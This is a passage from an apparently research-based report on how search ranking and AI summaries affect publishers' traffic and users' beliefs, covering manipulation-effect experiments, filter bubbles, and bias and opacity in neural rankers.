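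Publishers who can opt out of Google's AI features don't know how many clicks they would give up. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced figures for how often a site appears in AI features, but in November publishers were still waiting for click figures. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that, a month before the UK deadline, Google had nothing to announce about further data. Publishers also expected the click figures to arrive around the Christmas shopping season, when few want to experiment with their traffic.

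In the best-known test, search consultant Cyrus Shepard took a single website out of Google's AI features and later put it back. He concluded in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026) that AI citations matter much more than he had thought. He estimated that the site had received about nine clicks per 1,000 appearances in AI features (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*). Clicks on the site's ordinary links also fell. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) appears to describe the same test.

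Shepard suggests that people who see a site's name in an overview are more likely to click its ordinary link further down. That could be right, but he didn't compare the site with a similar one that stayed in the overviews, so a normal dip in interest could have produced the same pattern. We also can't tell from one site what would happen to a newspaper.

### Can opting out bring visits back?

Overviews kept appearing for Shepard's searches while his site was excluded from them. Opting out therefore removes a site's links from the overview but not the overview itself, which still draws clicks away from the results below.

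Suppose ten sites answer the same question, and each would get 100 visits if Google showed no overview. With an overview, each gets 60 visits from ordinary links and 3 from links in the overview. If only one site leaves the overview, its visits drop from 63 to 60. If all ten left and Google had nothing to summarise, each could get 100, but no site gains by leaving first.

The argument that opting out can't restore visits is strong for common facts. It is weaker for a site with information that nobody else has, such as its own product tests or an exclusive investigation, because without that site the overview may be much worse or may not appear. But other sites can report the main findings, and Google can summarise those reports instead. Subscription sites have another reason to opt out, since they may care more about not giving their work away than about a few extra visits.

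The CMA acknowledged publishers' concerns that they might feel unable to opt out, but it expects the opt-out control to help them bargain with Google over payment. Publishers can gain leverage by threatening to opt out, even if none do, as long as Google believes them. So far, they have mainly shown that they are afraid to opt out. In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers' content. After Google announced further AI changes to search in May, the CMA said it could bring that work forward if needed.

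## Does the order of results change what people believe?

When people click less, they learn more from the results page itself. Those who do click tend to start at the top, so the ranking system may also influence what they believe.

Almost none of this research isolates the effect of learned ranking, and the same is true of the studies of whether people find what they need. In most experiments on search and belief, the researchers choose the order of results themselves, so the findings apply to any ranking, learned or not.

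### Do people trust a page because it ranks high?

In the 2005 eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues, students favoured the top results even when the researchers had secretly changed the order. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, reported a similar experiment in 2007. It also found that the students looked more carefully when the order was worse, but still did less well at their tasks.

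The two papers share several authors and probably describe the same 22 students, so they count as one piece of evidence. Techdirt's *In Google We Trust* (2007) pointed out that the students all came from one university, and that relying on Google's order makes sense if Google is usually right.

About ten years later, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* repeated the experiment with 25 people. Position still had more influence than relevance on where people looked, but relevance now mattered more for what they clicked.

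People may click the first search result just to save effort, whether or not they trust it. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) measured clicks and trust separately, using searches about Covid-19. People clicked higher results more often but didn't rate them as more trustworthy. A high rank may therefore influence beliefs mainly by affecting which pages people read.

### The search engine manipulation effect

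Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on this question in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprints them in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to the US Senate. The two researchers built a mock search engine, Kadoodle, that worked much like Google but let them set the order of the results.

In the first experiments, people recruited around San Diego answered questions about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Most participants knew almost nothing about either candidate. They read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes searching, and then chose again.

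All participants could open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In later experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving a page that favoured the other candidate into third or fourth place.

| Election and participants | People | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Net gain as a share of everyone shown a biased order |
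|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| Australia, San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| Australia, San Diego, opposing page in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| Australia, online participants across the US | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India, undecided voters during the 2014 campaign | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Few people seemed to notice the bias. In the large US experiment, 8.6% showed some awareness of it, and in India only 0.5% did. To avoid suggesting the bias to participants, Epstein and Robertson asked only whether anything about the results had "bothered" them, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some who noticed.

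Warning people about biased rankings reduced the effect on their votes. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband in the UK. Without a warning, votes for the candidate whom the order favoured rose by 39.0%. The rise was 22.1% with a banner naming that candidate, and 13.8% when the researchers also labelled each result with the candidate it favoured. With the banner and labels, people also spent more time on lower results.

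Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect completely, which is true almost by definition because the alternating order was the neutral condition.

These experiments are good evidence that order can affect opinions, because people were randomly assigned to different orders of the same pages. They don't test learned ranking, since human raters scored the pages and the researchers sorted them.

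### What do the percentages mean?

The third column of the table shows what Epstein and Robertson call "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people supporting the candidate their results favoured. In the large US experiment, 1,400 people saw a biased order. Of these, 701 supported the favoured candidate before searching and 961 did afterwards. The increase of 260 is 37.1% of 701, but only 18.6% of 1,400.

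In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticises the measure because it is easy to mistake for the share of voters who changed their minds. Epstein and Robertson make this mistake when they call it the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. In a two-way race that starts out even, the measure is roughly double the true share.

Zweig also rejects their formula for the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn:

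margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

This objection is overstated. Each person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. In an even two-way race, this doubling cancels the halving above, so the formula works.

She is right that the neutral group should serve as a baseline. Support for Gillard in that group rose by 6.3 percentage points, perhaps because the pages made Gillard look like the better candidate. Without the baseline, the bias seems to work much better for Gillard, who gained 24.6 points when the order favoured her, than for Abbott, who gained 12.6 when it favoured him. Measured against the neutral group, the effects are almost equal, at 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott.

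The two most quoted figures for the manipulation effect are "20% or more" and "80%". Zweig traces the 20% to the Indian experiment, where the measured effect was 10.6%. It rises to 19.8% if the researchers exclude 56 people who turned against the favoured candidate. They argue that a real manipulator would avoid showing biased results to such people, but the manipulator would have to be able to identify them in advance.

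The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the large US experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. With enough small groups, some will show very large effects by chance. In India, the estimates ranged from 72.7% for unemployed men in Kerala to −11.8% for conservative women.

### Could this decide a real election?

The Indian experiment is the closest to a real election, because its participants chose among candidates they knew (Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi) during a campaign. The favoured candidate gained 2% to 4% of the people in each group, much less than in the Australian experiments. Familiarity with the candidates is a likely reason. In the large US experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well.

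Suppose 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided. A search engine could then reach eight undecided voters in every hundred. If it moved 18.6% of them, as in the large US experiment, it could overturn a lead of about 3 percentage points. At the Indian rate of 3.6%, that falls to at most about 0.6 points. Some elections are that close, but most are decided by wider margins.

Epstein goes much further in a ProMarket article, claiming that Google has probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper estimated that nearly 25% of national elections have margins under 3%. If the later figure comes from that estimate, it counts elections that a biased search engine might be able to change, whether or not one did. To show that Google decided an election, researchers would need evidence that its results consistently favoured one candidate and that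 enough undecided voters used them.

*Novelty in News Search*, an audit of news searches during the 2020 US election, cites some evidence of a modest left-leaning tilt in Google's results. Such a tilt is much weaker than ranking every page for one candidate above every page for the other. Voters also hear from friends, television and the campaigns, which can counteract what a search engine shows them.

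The effect may not last, either. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that opinion changes produced in a laboratory sometimes fade within hours, but they expect repeated exposure to strengthen them. Epstein's group later tested this on simulated platforms. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes the effect as additive, meaning each further exposure to similarly biased content increased the total shift. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the shift would last until polling day in a real campaign.

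The effect extends beyond opinions of candidates. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports opinion shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% on three topics unrelated to elections, among people without strong views. The order of results can influence people who have little other information, but these experiments don't measure how often that happens outside the laboratory.

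### Does Google put people in filter bubbles?

A search engine could also affect beliefs by showing different people different pages. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" to describe personalised results trapping people among information they already agree with. If Google did this, conservatives and liberals who typed the same query would see news that suited their own side.

In an early audit, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2013) found that personalisation was limited, affecting 11.7% of results on average. They could trace the differences only to users' locations and whether they had logged in to a Google account. The study predates RankBrain, so it can't show how Google's later learned systems behave.

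Ronald Robertson, Epstein's co-author in 2015, later led a study of what people saw and chose on the real Google. Stening (2023) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature*, in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them and the news they then visited. The data covered 275 people around the 2018 US elections and 418 around the 2020 elections.

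People's political leanings had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but a more consistent one with the results they followed. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude* adds that strong partisans on both sides visited considerably more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them. Strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats. The study concluded that Google contributed little to these visits compared with other routes, such as going straight to a favourite site.

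This is evidence about people's own choices. Google's ranking was partly learned by 2018, so the study shows that a partly learned system can operate without strongly sorting people by party. It doesn't show what the learned parts contributed, because there was no unlearned version for comparison. It also didn't test whether the news changed anyone's beliefs.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that Google tailors news to people's politics. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that his group had been looking for such an effect since 2013 and had never found it. But some participants saw highly partisan and unreliable news, and a page that was the same for everyone could still mislead them all. Katherine Ognyanova, another of the researchers, warned in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like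 Google "off the hook".

AI Overviews may be different. Xu and colleagues, whose audit used browsers with no search history, don't know how overviews vary between users.

### Can searching make a false story more believable?

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They showed people news articles, mostly recent ones, and compared the participants' judgements with those of professional fact-checkers.

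Searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search were 19% more likely (about 6 percentage points) to rate a false or misleading article as true than people who weren't. Searching also increased belief in true news from low-quality sources, but the evidence that it did so for true news from mainstream sources was inconsistent.

To find out why, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the results people saw. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. A false story may spread across several unreliable websites before any reliable source has checked it, and people who search for it will then find apparent confirmation. Researchers call this lack of reliable information a data void.

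The wording of a query also affects whether people see unreliable sources. When people searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. A false headline often contains distinctive phrases that only websites repeating the story use, so a search engine that matches the words closely will find those websites.

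The experiments are good evidence that encouraging people to search can backfire, because the researchers randomly chose whom to encourage. The explanation is less certain, because people chose their own queries, and those who pasted in a headline may already have been more inclined to believe it. The effect also can't be attributed to learned ranking, because an older ranking formula would find the same repeated phrases, and no ranking function can put reliable pages first if they don't exist yet.

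Other studies found that searching helps people doubt misinformation. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports that online search reduced false beliefs whatever people were trying to find out. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching for more information. Their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

The results may differ because of which pages were available to find. There were many reliable pages about well-known Covid-19 claims, while an obscure political story may have attracted no corrections. But Aslett and colleagues also found the harmful effect with months-old articles and with articles about Covid-19, so a lack of time for fact-checking can't be the whole explanation. Searching online is still a reasonable way to check a widely discussed claim, but it can mislead people who paste in the headline and count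 how many sites agree.

### What if the query already contains the answer?

People can also get one-sided results without any false news or personalisation. Someone who suspects caffeine is bad for them may search for "caffeine health risks", while someone who enjoys coffee may search for "caffeine health benefits". Both searches can return accurate, relevant pages that confirm what the person already thought.

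*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on topics such as nuclear energy, crime rates and bitcoin. People's existing beliefs influenced the words they searched for, and the narrow results that followed limited how much they changed their minds. This happened with both Google and ChatGPT.

Prompting people to allow for the bias in their own searches had little effect, but changing the results worked better. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that returned broader information than users searched for, and people who used them updated their beliefs more.

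These experiments mainly show how users' choices interact with any system that answers the exact question. For the first caffeine query, BM25 would favour pages about risks because they contain the word "risks", and a dual encoder would favour them because their meaning is close to the query's. Better matching could make the problem worse, though these experiments didn't compare the two methods.

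These findings also explain how people can end up with different information even though Google barely personalises the news. Robertson and colleagues measured what Google showed people for queries they had chosen themselves, and found only small partisan differences. The narrow search effect may therefore be weaker for everyday political searches than for questions where people include their suspicion in the query. When a question has a well-established answer, adding opposing views could make a fringe claim look more credible than it is.

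### Do AI summaries change people's opinions?

An answer at the top of the page could have more influence than a link there, because people can read it without clicking. Before AI Overviews existed, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested biased answer boxes and spoken answers from digital assistants on 1,736 Americans, again using an Australian election.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested written summaries on four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of 12 search results in random order. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only these results.

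The other participants also saw a 100-word summary written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had told the model to describe either only the benefits or only the harms, using information from the same results. They placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page.

On a six-point scale from unfavourable to favourable, people's average attitude was 0.38 points higher than the control group's after a summary of benefits and 0.40 points lower after a summary of harms. Summaries of harms also shifted people's policy views and stated intentions by about a third of a point. The effects of benefit summaries on these two measures were small enough to be due to chance.

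A summary's position mattered less than its presence. A harm summary at the top lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more than the same summary in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Position had no clear effect on policy views or intentions.

Only the comparison between the top and the middle tests the effect of position, and neither comparison tests learned ranking. The experiment also doesn't show that AI-written text is especially persuasive, because it didn't include a summary written by a person. A summary of harms repeats points from four of the results and leaves out the other side, so it might influence people no matter who wrote it.

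Participants saw results they couldn't click on, with made-up web addresses, and answered the questions immediately afterwards. The median participant finished the study in under five minutes. People with a real decision to make might read further, and the effect could fade.

The summaries were also more one-sided than many real ones. Still, Grossman and colleagues found that a third of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes-or-no answer, so some searchers see a clear position first. For comparison, many people in the SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues accepted a wrong number from a language model without checking it.

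Nobody has yet established how often errors in real AI Overviews lead to false beliefs, and Xu and colleagues list this as a question for future research. They also suspect that people who phrase their searches as questions tend to know less about the topic, and overviews appear far more often for these searches. In the mock-page experiment, summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue, so the people most likely to see an overview may also be among the easiest to persuade.

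## Whom and what does learned ranking serve worse?

Engineers usually judge a change to a ranking function by its average score over many queries. Suppose a change raises NDCG by 0.02 on 95% of queries and lowers it by 0.20 on the other 5%. The average rises by 0.009, so the change looks like an improvement, even if most of the losses fall on the same small group of people.

### How can a model that is right on average fail particular people?

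A learned function works best on queries and pages like those it was trained on. Rare queries, small languages and unusual subjects provide few training examples. That is probably why clicks were less useful than a language model's labels for rare queries in the Baidu experiments described earlier.

Clicks also reflect what most searchers want. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 20 want the metal. In the same position, a page about the planet gets four times as many clicks as a page about the metal. A function that scores each page separately may then fill the first screen of results with astronomy. That leaves nothing for the 20 who want the metal, even though a tenth page about the planet adds little for the other 80.

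Labels depend on which pages people chose to judge, so a model trained on them can learn to favor features that have nothing to do with relevance. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) began with an artificial example. They put a meaningless tag at the start of 90% of the relevant texts and 10% of the others, then trained small dual encoders on them. The models learned to rank tagged texts higher, which made relevant texts without the tag harder to find. The tag did not affect BM25.

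In real training data, a page's style can act like that tag. Valentini and colleagues found that texts labelled relevant tend to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or very technical texts often go unjudged. They then paired similar Wikipedia paragraphs that differed in how much they resembled the labelled texts, and had a language model write queries for each. Three strong dual encoders found the paragraph closer to the labelled texts much more easily, while the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. A short practical guide may therefore rank below an encyclopedia-style page that answers the question no better.

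### Do neural models add gender bias?

Models also learn associations from their training text, such as the one between "nurse" and "she". In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) tested whether this affects ranking. They ran 1,765 queries that don't refer to a gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", on MS MARCO with BM25 and six neural models.

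One measure of gender bias is the share of top results that contain a male word, such as "he" or "man", minus the share that contain a female word. For the top ten results, the difference was 3.9 percentage points with BM25, 5.6 with a smaller BERT model and 5.2 with a larger one. All the systems returned more results with male words than with female words, and the difference was larger for the neural models than for BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons. The smaller BERT model increased the difference by 1.7 points over BM25, equivalent to about one passage in every six lists of ten.

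Rekabsaz and Schedl compared old and new methods on the same text, but their results probably overstate the effect on ordinary searches, because they drew their queries from those with the most skewed results. A passage containing "he" may also be a biography with no stereotype in it. The larger BERT model ranked passages better than the smaller one and was slightly less skewed, so better ranking doesn't have to bring more bias. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) uses the same measures to test a model with an adjustable setting that trades ranking quality against gender balance.

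### Noble's argument about Google

The best-known example of racial stereotyping in search comes from Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and African American studies. She told Chamberlain, an editor at the University of Illinois, that her 2011 Google search for "black girls" returned many pornographic websites, including the top result.

In her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble argues that racist and sexist search results are more than occasional glitches. She attributes them to the values of the people who write the ranking rules and to Google's advertising business, which gives the company reasons to favour something other than the most reliable information. She concludes that companies like Google should be broken up and regulated.

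Noble's examples show that an ordinary query about a group of people could return degrading results at the top of the page. By August 2012, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", but she still found it for other groups, including Latina and Asian girls. She chose the searches herself, so they don't show how common the problem was.

They also reveal little about learned ranking, because engineers still wrote most of Google's ranking by hand in 2011. Pornographic sites may have ranked well because they used the phrase often and attracted many links and clicks. A formula with no commercial aim could have produced the same list, so Noble's claim about Google's motives needs other evidence.

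Later audits tested more queries and found related patterns. *Foreign beauties want to meet you* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022) found that Google's text results sexualised women, particularly those from the Global South. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found that Google's own image software was more likely to classify results as "racy" for "Brazilian women", "Thai women" or "Ukrainian women" than for "American women". That software may itself be biased, but the results also differed in subject, and a search for "German women" was more likely to show politicians and athletes.

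### Do image results exaggerate stereotypes?

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) measured exaggeration of gender stereotypes by comparing image results with US employment statistics. They collected Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 and had people label the gender of those shown.

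The study's model predicts that women appear in about 45% of the images for an occupation in which half the workers are women. Some evidence, just short of the usual statistical threshold, also suggested that results exaggerated the majority gender's share. In male-dominated occupations both effects reduced the share of images showing women, while in female-dominated ones they roughly cancelled out.

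Kay and colleagues then asked people to pick an image of each occupation for a business presentation. People were more likely to choose one that matched the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or competent the person looked. If people click the same way, a search engine that learns from clicks will rank images that fit the stereotype higher.

Skewed image results had a small effect on people's beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, then estimated it again two weeks later, just after seeing results with an altered gender balance. The images accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, so seeing 90% women instead of 10% would raise someone's estimate by about 6 percentage points.

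In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, then repeated the search in 52 countries three months later. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, and about half in Iceland and Finland. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more images of men, and inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Other factors clearly matter too, since women made up about 70% of the results in Belgium.

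In a follow-up experiment, 130 Americans saw images for unfamiliar trades, such as "peruker", an old word for a wigmaker. Some sets showed nine men for every woman, and others showed equal numbers. Participants then chose between a man and a woman applying for the job, and they picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced images. The choices were hypothetical, and participants made them immediately after seeing the images, with almost no other information, so they don't show how much search results affect real hiring.

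Whether such results count as biased depends on the benchmark. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched Google Images for members of legislatures in 56 countries. Women made up an average of about 29% of the people shown for lower chambers, far below half but slightly above their 26.7% share of the world's parliamentary seats. On average, the images reflected the legislatures accurately. In experiments with more extreme imbalances, voters underestimated the share of women or nonwhite politicians by roughly 10 percentage points, which made candidates from those groups seem less electable.

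These image studies looked at Google's finished results, so they can't separate learned ranking from the photographs available on the web.

### Does search work equally well in every language?

Much of the labelled data for training rankers, including MS MARCO, is in English, and so is much of the text used for pre-training. Models also tend to split words from less common languages into more tokens, so a model limited to 512 tokens covers less of a page in those languages.

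Multilingual models partly make up for this by using the same parameters for many languages. If a model learns to place a Swahili sentence near its English translation, training on English queries can also improve Swahili search. The model can even match a Swahili query to a useful English page, which BM25 can't do unless the two share words.

MIRACL, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, covers 18 languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Yoruba. BGE-M3, the embedding model mentioned earlier, beats BM25 in all 18, according to its developers. Multilingual models have therefore improved search for speakers of smaller languages, at least on encyclopedia text.

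That doesn't mean the languages are now equally well served. MIRACL's scores can't be compared directly between languages, because each has its own queries and collection. English Wikipedia supplies tens of millions of passages and Yoruba Wikipedia only tens of thousands, so the right Yoruba passage is easier to find, if it exists. The benchmark doesn't count questions that nobody has answered in Yoruba. Gains also may not carry over to specialised text, as the Greek experiments described earlier showed.

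Word matching also handles some languages poorly. In Finnish, "talo" means "house" and "talossa" means "in the house", but BM25 treats the two words as unrelated unless engineers add rules for word endings.

### Do neural models prefer machine-written text?

For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues used Meta's language model Llama 2 to rewrite every passage in two collections without changing the meaning. They mixed the rewrites with the originals and checked which version each search system ranked higher. In a sample of 100 pairs, judges who didn't know which version was which found the two equally relevant in nearly every case, although the judges were the researchers and their colleagues.

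The table shows results for 300 queries about scientific papers. The scores are NDCG for the top result, multiplied by 100. Each is roughly the percentage of queries for which that version of a relevant passage came first. The last column is the human score minus the machine score, divided by their average.

| Method | Human version | Machine version | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 | +23.9% |
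| Contriever, a dual encoder | 24.0 | 31.0 | −25.5% |
| TAS-B, a dual encoder | 20.0 | 31.7 | −45.3% |
| BM25, then monoT5, a cross-encoder | 19.7 | 39.7 | −67.3% |

Dai and colleagues called the preference source bias. It was much smaller across the top five results than for the top result alone, with TAS-B's difference at −9.7% on this collection and −2.4% on the other, which came from Wikipedia. BM25's preference for human text was also less stable. It disappeared for the top result when ChatGPT did the rewriting, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching methods vary in which source they favour.

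One proposed cause, developed in *Perplexity Trap* (2025), is that language models write predictable text, which neural rankers, also built on language models, process more easily. Perplexity measures this predictability and is lower when a model assigns each word a higher probability.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced source bias, the tendency of rankers to favor LLM-generated text, but found little support for the idea that predictability causes it. If it did, a ranker should usually give a higher score to the version of a text that is more predictable to that ranker. Contriever did so only 42% of the time on the scientific collection, less often than chance.

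Training data mattered more. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on the scientific collection; afterwards, it favoured machine text by 25.5%. Xion and Nejdl's figures show a less consistent shift than they describe. After the training, models favoured machine text for the top result in seven of eight comparisons, but in two of those seven they had favoured it more strongly before training.

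Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 models on 14 collections. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels tended to rank LLM-generated text above human-written text on every collection, though the difference was not always statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and models trained without relevance labels gave mixed results.

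Huang, Bi and colleagues suggest that ranking models favour machine-written text because they learn from the training labels to associate fluency with relevance. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text tends to be more fluent than human text. But perplexity had only a tiny correlation with the models' scores, about −0.02 to −0.03, so fluency as measured by perplexity can explain only a small part of the preference. Choosing negative examples that were as fluent as the positive ones reduced the bias.

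Several widely studied models show source bias, but neural networks don't inevitably produce it. Removing it may lower ranking quality, since *Cocktail* (2024) found a trade-off between the two in over 1,000 experiments. These studies tested research models on rewritten passages, so they don't show whether Google or Bing favours machine-written pages.

The model that writes an answer may have a different preference from the one that retrieves the pages. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that language models that were told who had written each source could favour those labelled as human-written when attributing their answers.

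### How does ranking divide attention between sites?

A ranked list gives pages unequal attention even when they are almost equally good. Researchers call the attention a position brings exposure. A common definition of fairness requires exposure to be proportional to relevance, so for pages A and B, this ratio should be close to 1:

(exposure of A ÷ relevance of A) ÷ (exposure of B ÷ relevance of B)

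Suppose four pages have relevance 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the engine shows them in that order. With the examination rates used earlier, 80% of users look at the first page and 20% look at the fourth, so the first gets four times as much attention even though it is only about 4% more relevant. Per unit of relevance, the first page gets about 3.9 times as much attention as the fourth, or (0.8 ÷ 0.82) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.79).

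If the engine swapped these two pages in half of all searches, each would get 5,000 looks. Average DCG, with relevance as the gain, would fall by about 0.4%. Sharing attention this way harms users little when the pages are nearly equal, but more when one is clearly better.

Small differences matter most when they always favour the same sites. If pages from a large site score 0.01 higher on thousands of queries because people recognise its name, the site will rank first each time, and the resulting clicks can strengthen its lead. In the audit by Grossman and colleagues, about half of the top ordinary results came from very popular websites. This shows concentration but not unfairness, because those pages may have been better. To test for unfairness, researchers would need relevance judgements that aren't influenced by a site's fame.

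### Were the older methods fairer?

Sorting by score divides attention unequally whether or not the scores are learned, and the older signals also had biases. In Brin and Page's formula, a page with no incoming links has a PageRank of 0.15, however good it is. One link from a page with a PageRank of 10 and five outgoing links would add 0.85 × 10 ÷ 5, or 1.7. New sites and those outside well-connected communities therefore start with much lower scores. BM25 scores documents by the query words they contain, so it works better for people who know the words that relevant documents use.

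Neural models have been compared directly with BM25 on three of the problems in this section. They leaned further towards male words, had more trouble finding texts unlike those that people usually label, and in many cases ranked machine-written text higher than BM25 did. But the search engines people used before learned ranking relied on more than BM25. Google also used links, clicks and hand-written quality rules, and none of these comparisons included them.

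The comparisons also leave out people whom the older methods served worse, such as those who misspell their queries.

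## Can anyone explain why a page ranks where it does?

Researchers could compare BM25 with neural models in the previous section because they could run both on the same texts. A bicycle shop owner whose page drops from third to ninth on Google can't run such a test. Without an explanation, the owner doesn't know whether to rewrite the page, complain or wait, and nobody else can tell whether the drop was fair.

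People also want different things from an explanation, so what satisfies one person may be useless to another. The shop owner wants to know what to change, a Google engineer wants to know which part of the system to repair, and a regulator wants to know whether Google treated the shop as it treats others.

### Three causes of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* describes three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company hides its formula from competitors and spammers. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people can't read a formula or a program even if a company publishes it. The third is complexity, because a learned model may have so many interacting parameters that even an expert with full access can't follow how it computes a score.

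Publishing a formula would end the secrecy, and an expert could explain it to people who can't read it, but neither step helps much when the model is too complex for the expert to understand.

Even when ranking used hand-specified signals, most people couldn't explain a result, because Google never published its thresholds and few site owners would have had the technical knowledge to use them. But an engineer with access could explain a result exactly. Suppose a ranking function adds up three signals, and the bicycle shop's page gets 0.4 more than a competitor's page for its text, 0.7 less for its links and 0.1 less for its quality. The competitor is ahead by 0.4, mainly because of its links.

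Machine learning adds a new problem to the older ones. A neural network also calculates its score by arithmetic, and engineers can print every intermediate number. But most of those numbers don't correspond to anything like links or quality, so printing them doesn't explain the score.

The difference is one of degree. LambdaMART's decision trees test named signals, but a score that adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees is also hard to follow.

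### Why did Google's engineers hold back?

Google could have adopted learned ranking years before RankBrain. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) relays an account from Peter Norvig, a senior researcher at the company. He said Google's best learned model had by then matched, and sometimes beaten, the hand-tuned formula on the company's own quality measures, but Google kept the formula.

Norvig suggested two reasons. The engineers who wrote the formula believed they could still beat the model, and the search team worried a learned model might make catastrophic errors on queries unlike its training data. Later research gave that worry some support, since many early dual encoders did worse than BM25 on unfamiliar collections.

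Amit Singhal, who ran Google Search until February 2016, approved RankBrain but reportedly hesitated to use machine learning more widely. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* attributes his hesitation to the technology being unpredictable and opaque, though it doesn't quote him on this. Former Google engineer Edmond Lau says in Beanstalk's *Google passes torch to AI*, a marketing agency's blog post, that machine learning makes it hard to work out why one result ranks above another.

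Google kept making the same argument in public even after Singhal was succeeded by someone who had led its machine-learning work. In March 2017, Google's Gary Illyes said machine learning wouldn't take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2017).

Suppose Google ranks short pages too low because an engineer set a length threshold badly. Another engineer can find the threshold, move it and predict which pages will rise. If a neural network makes the same mistake, engineers can retrain it with more examples, but the new parameters may cause different mistakes on other queries. In The Christian Science Monitor, Chris Nicholson, the founder of an AI startup, says engineers would have to change such a system through "intuition, trial, and error".

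Hyung-Jin Kim also said that Google shapes most signals by hand to make them easier to repair. According to the notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, he added that Google can adjust how a signal treats unusual cases, for instance after its results attract criticism in the media.

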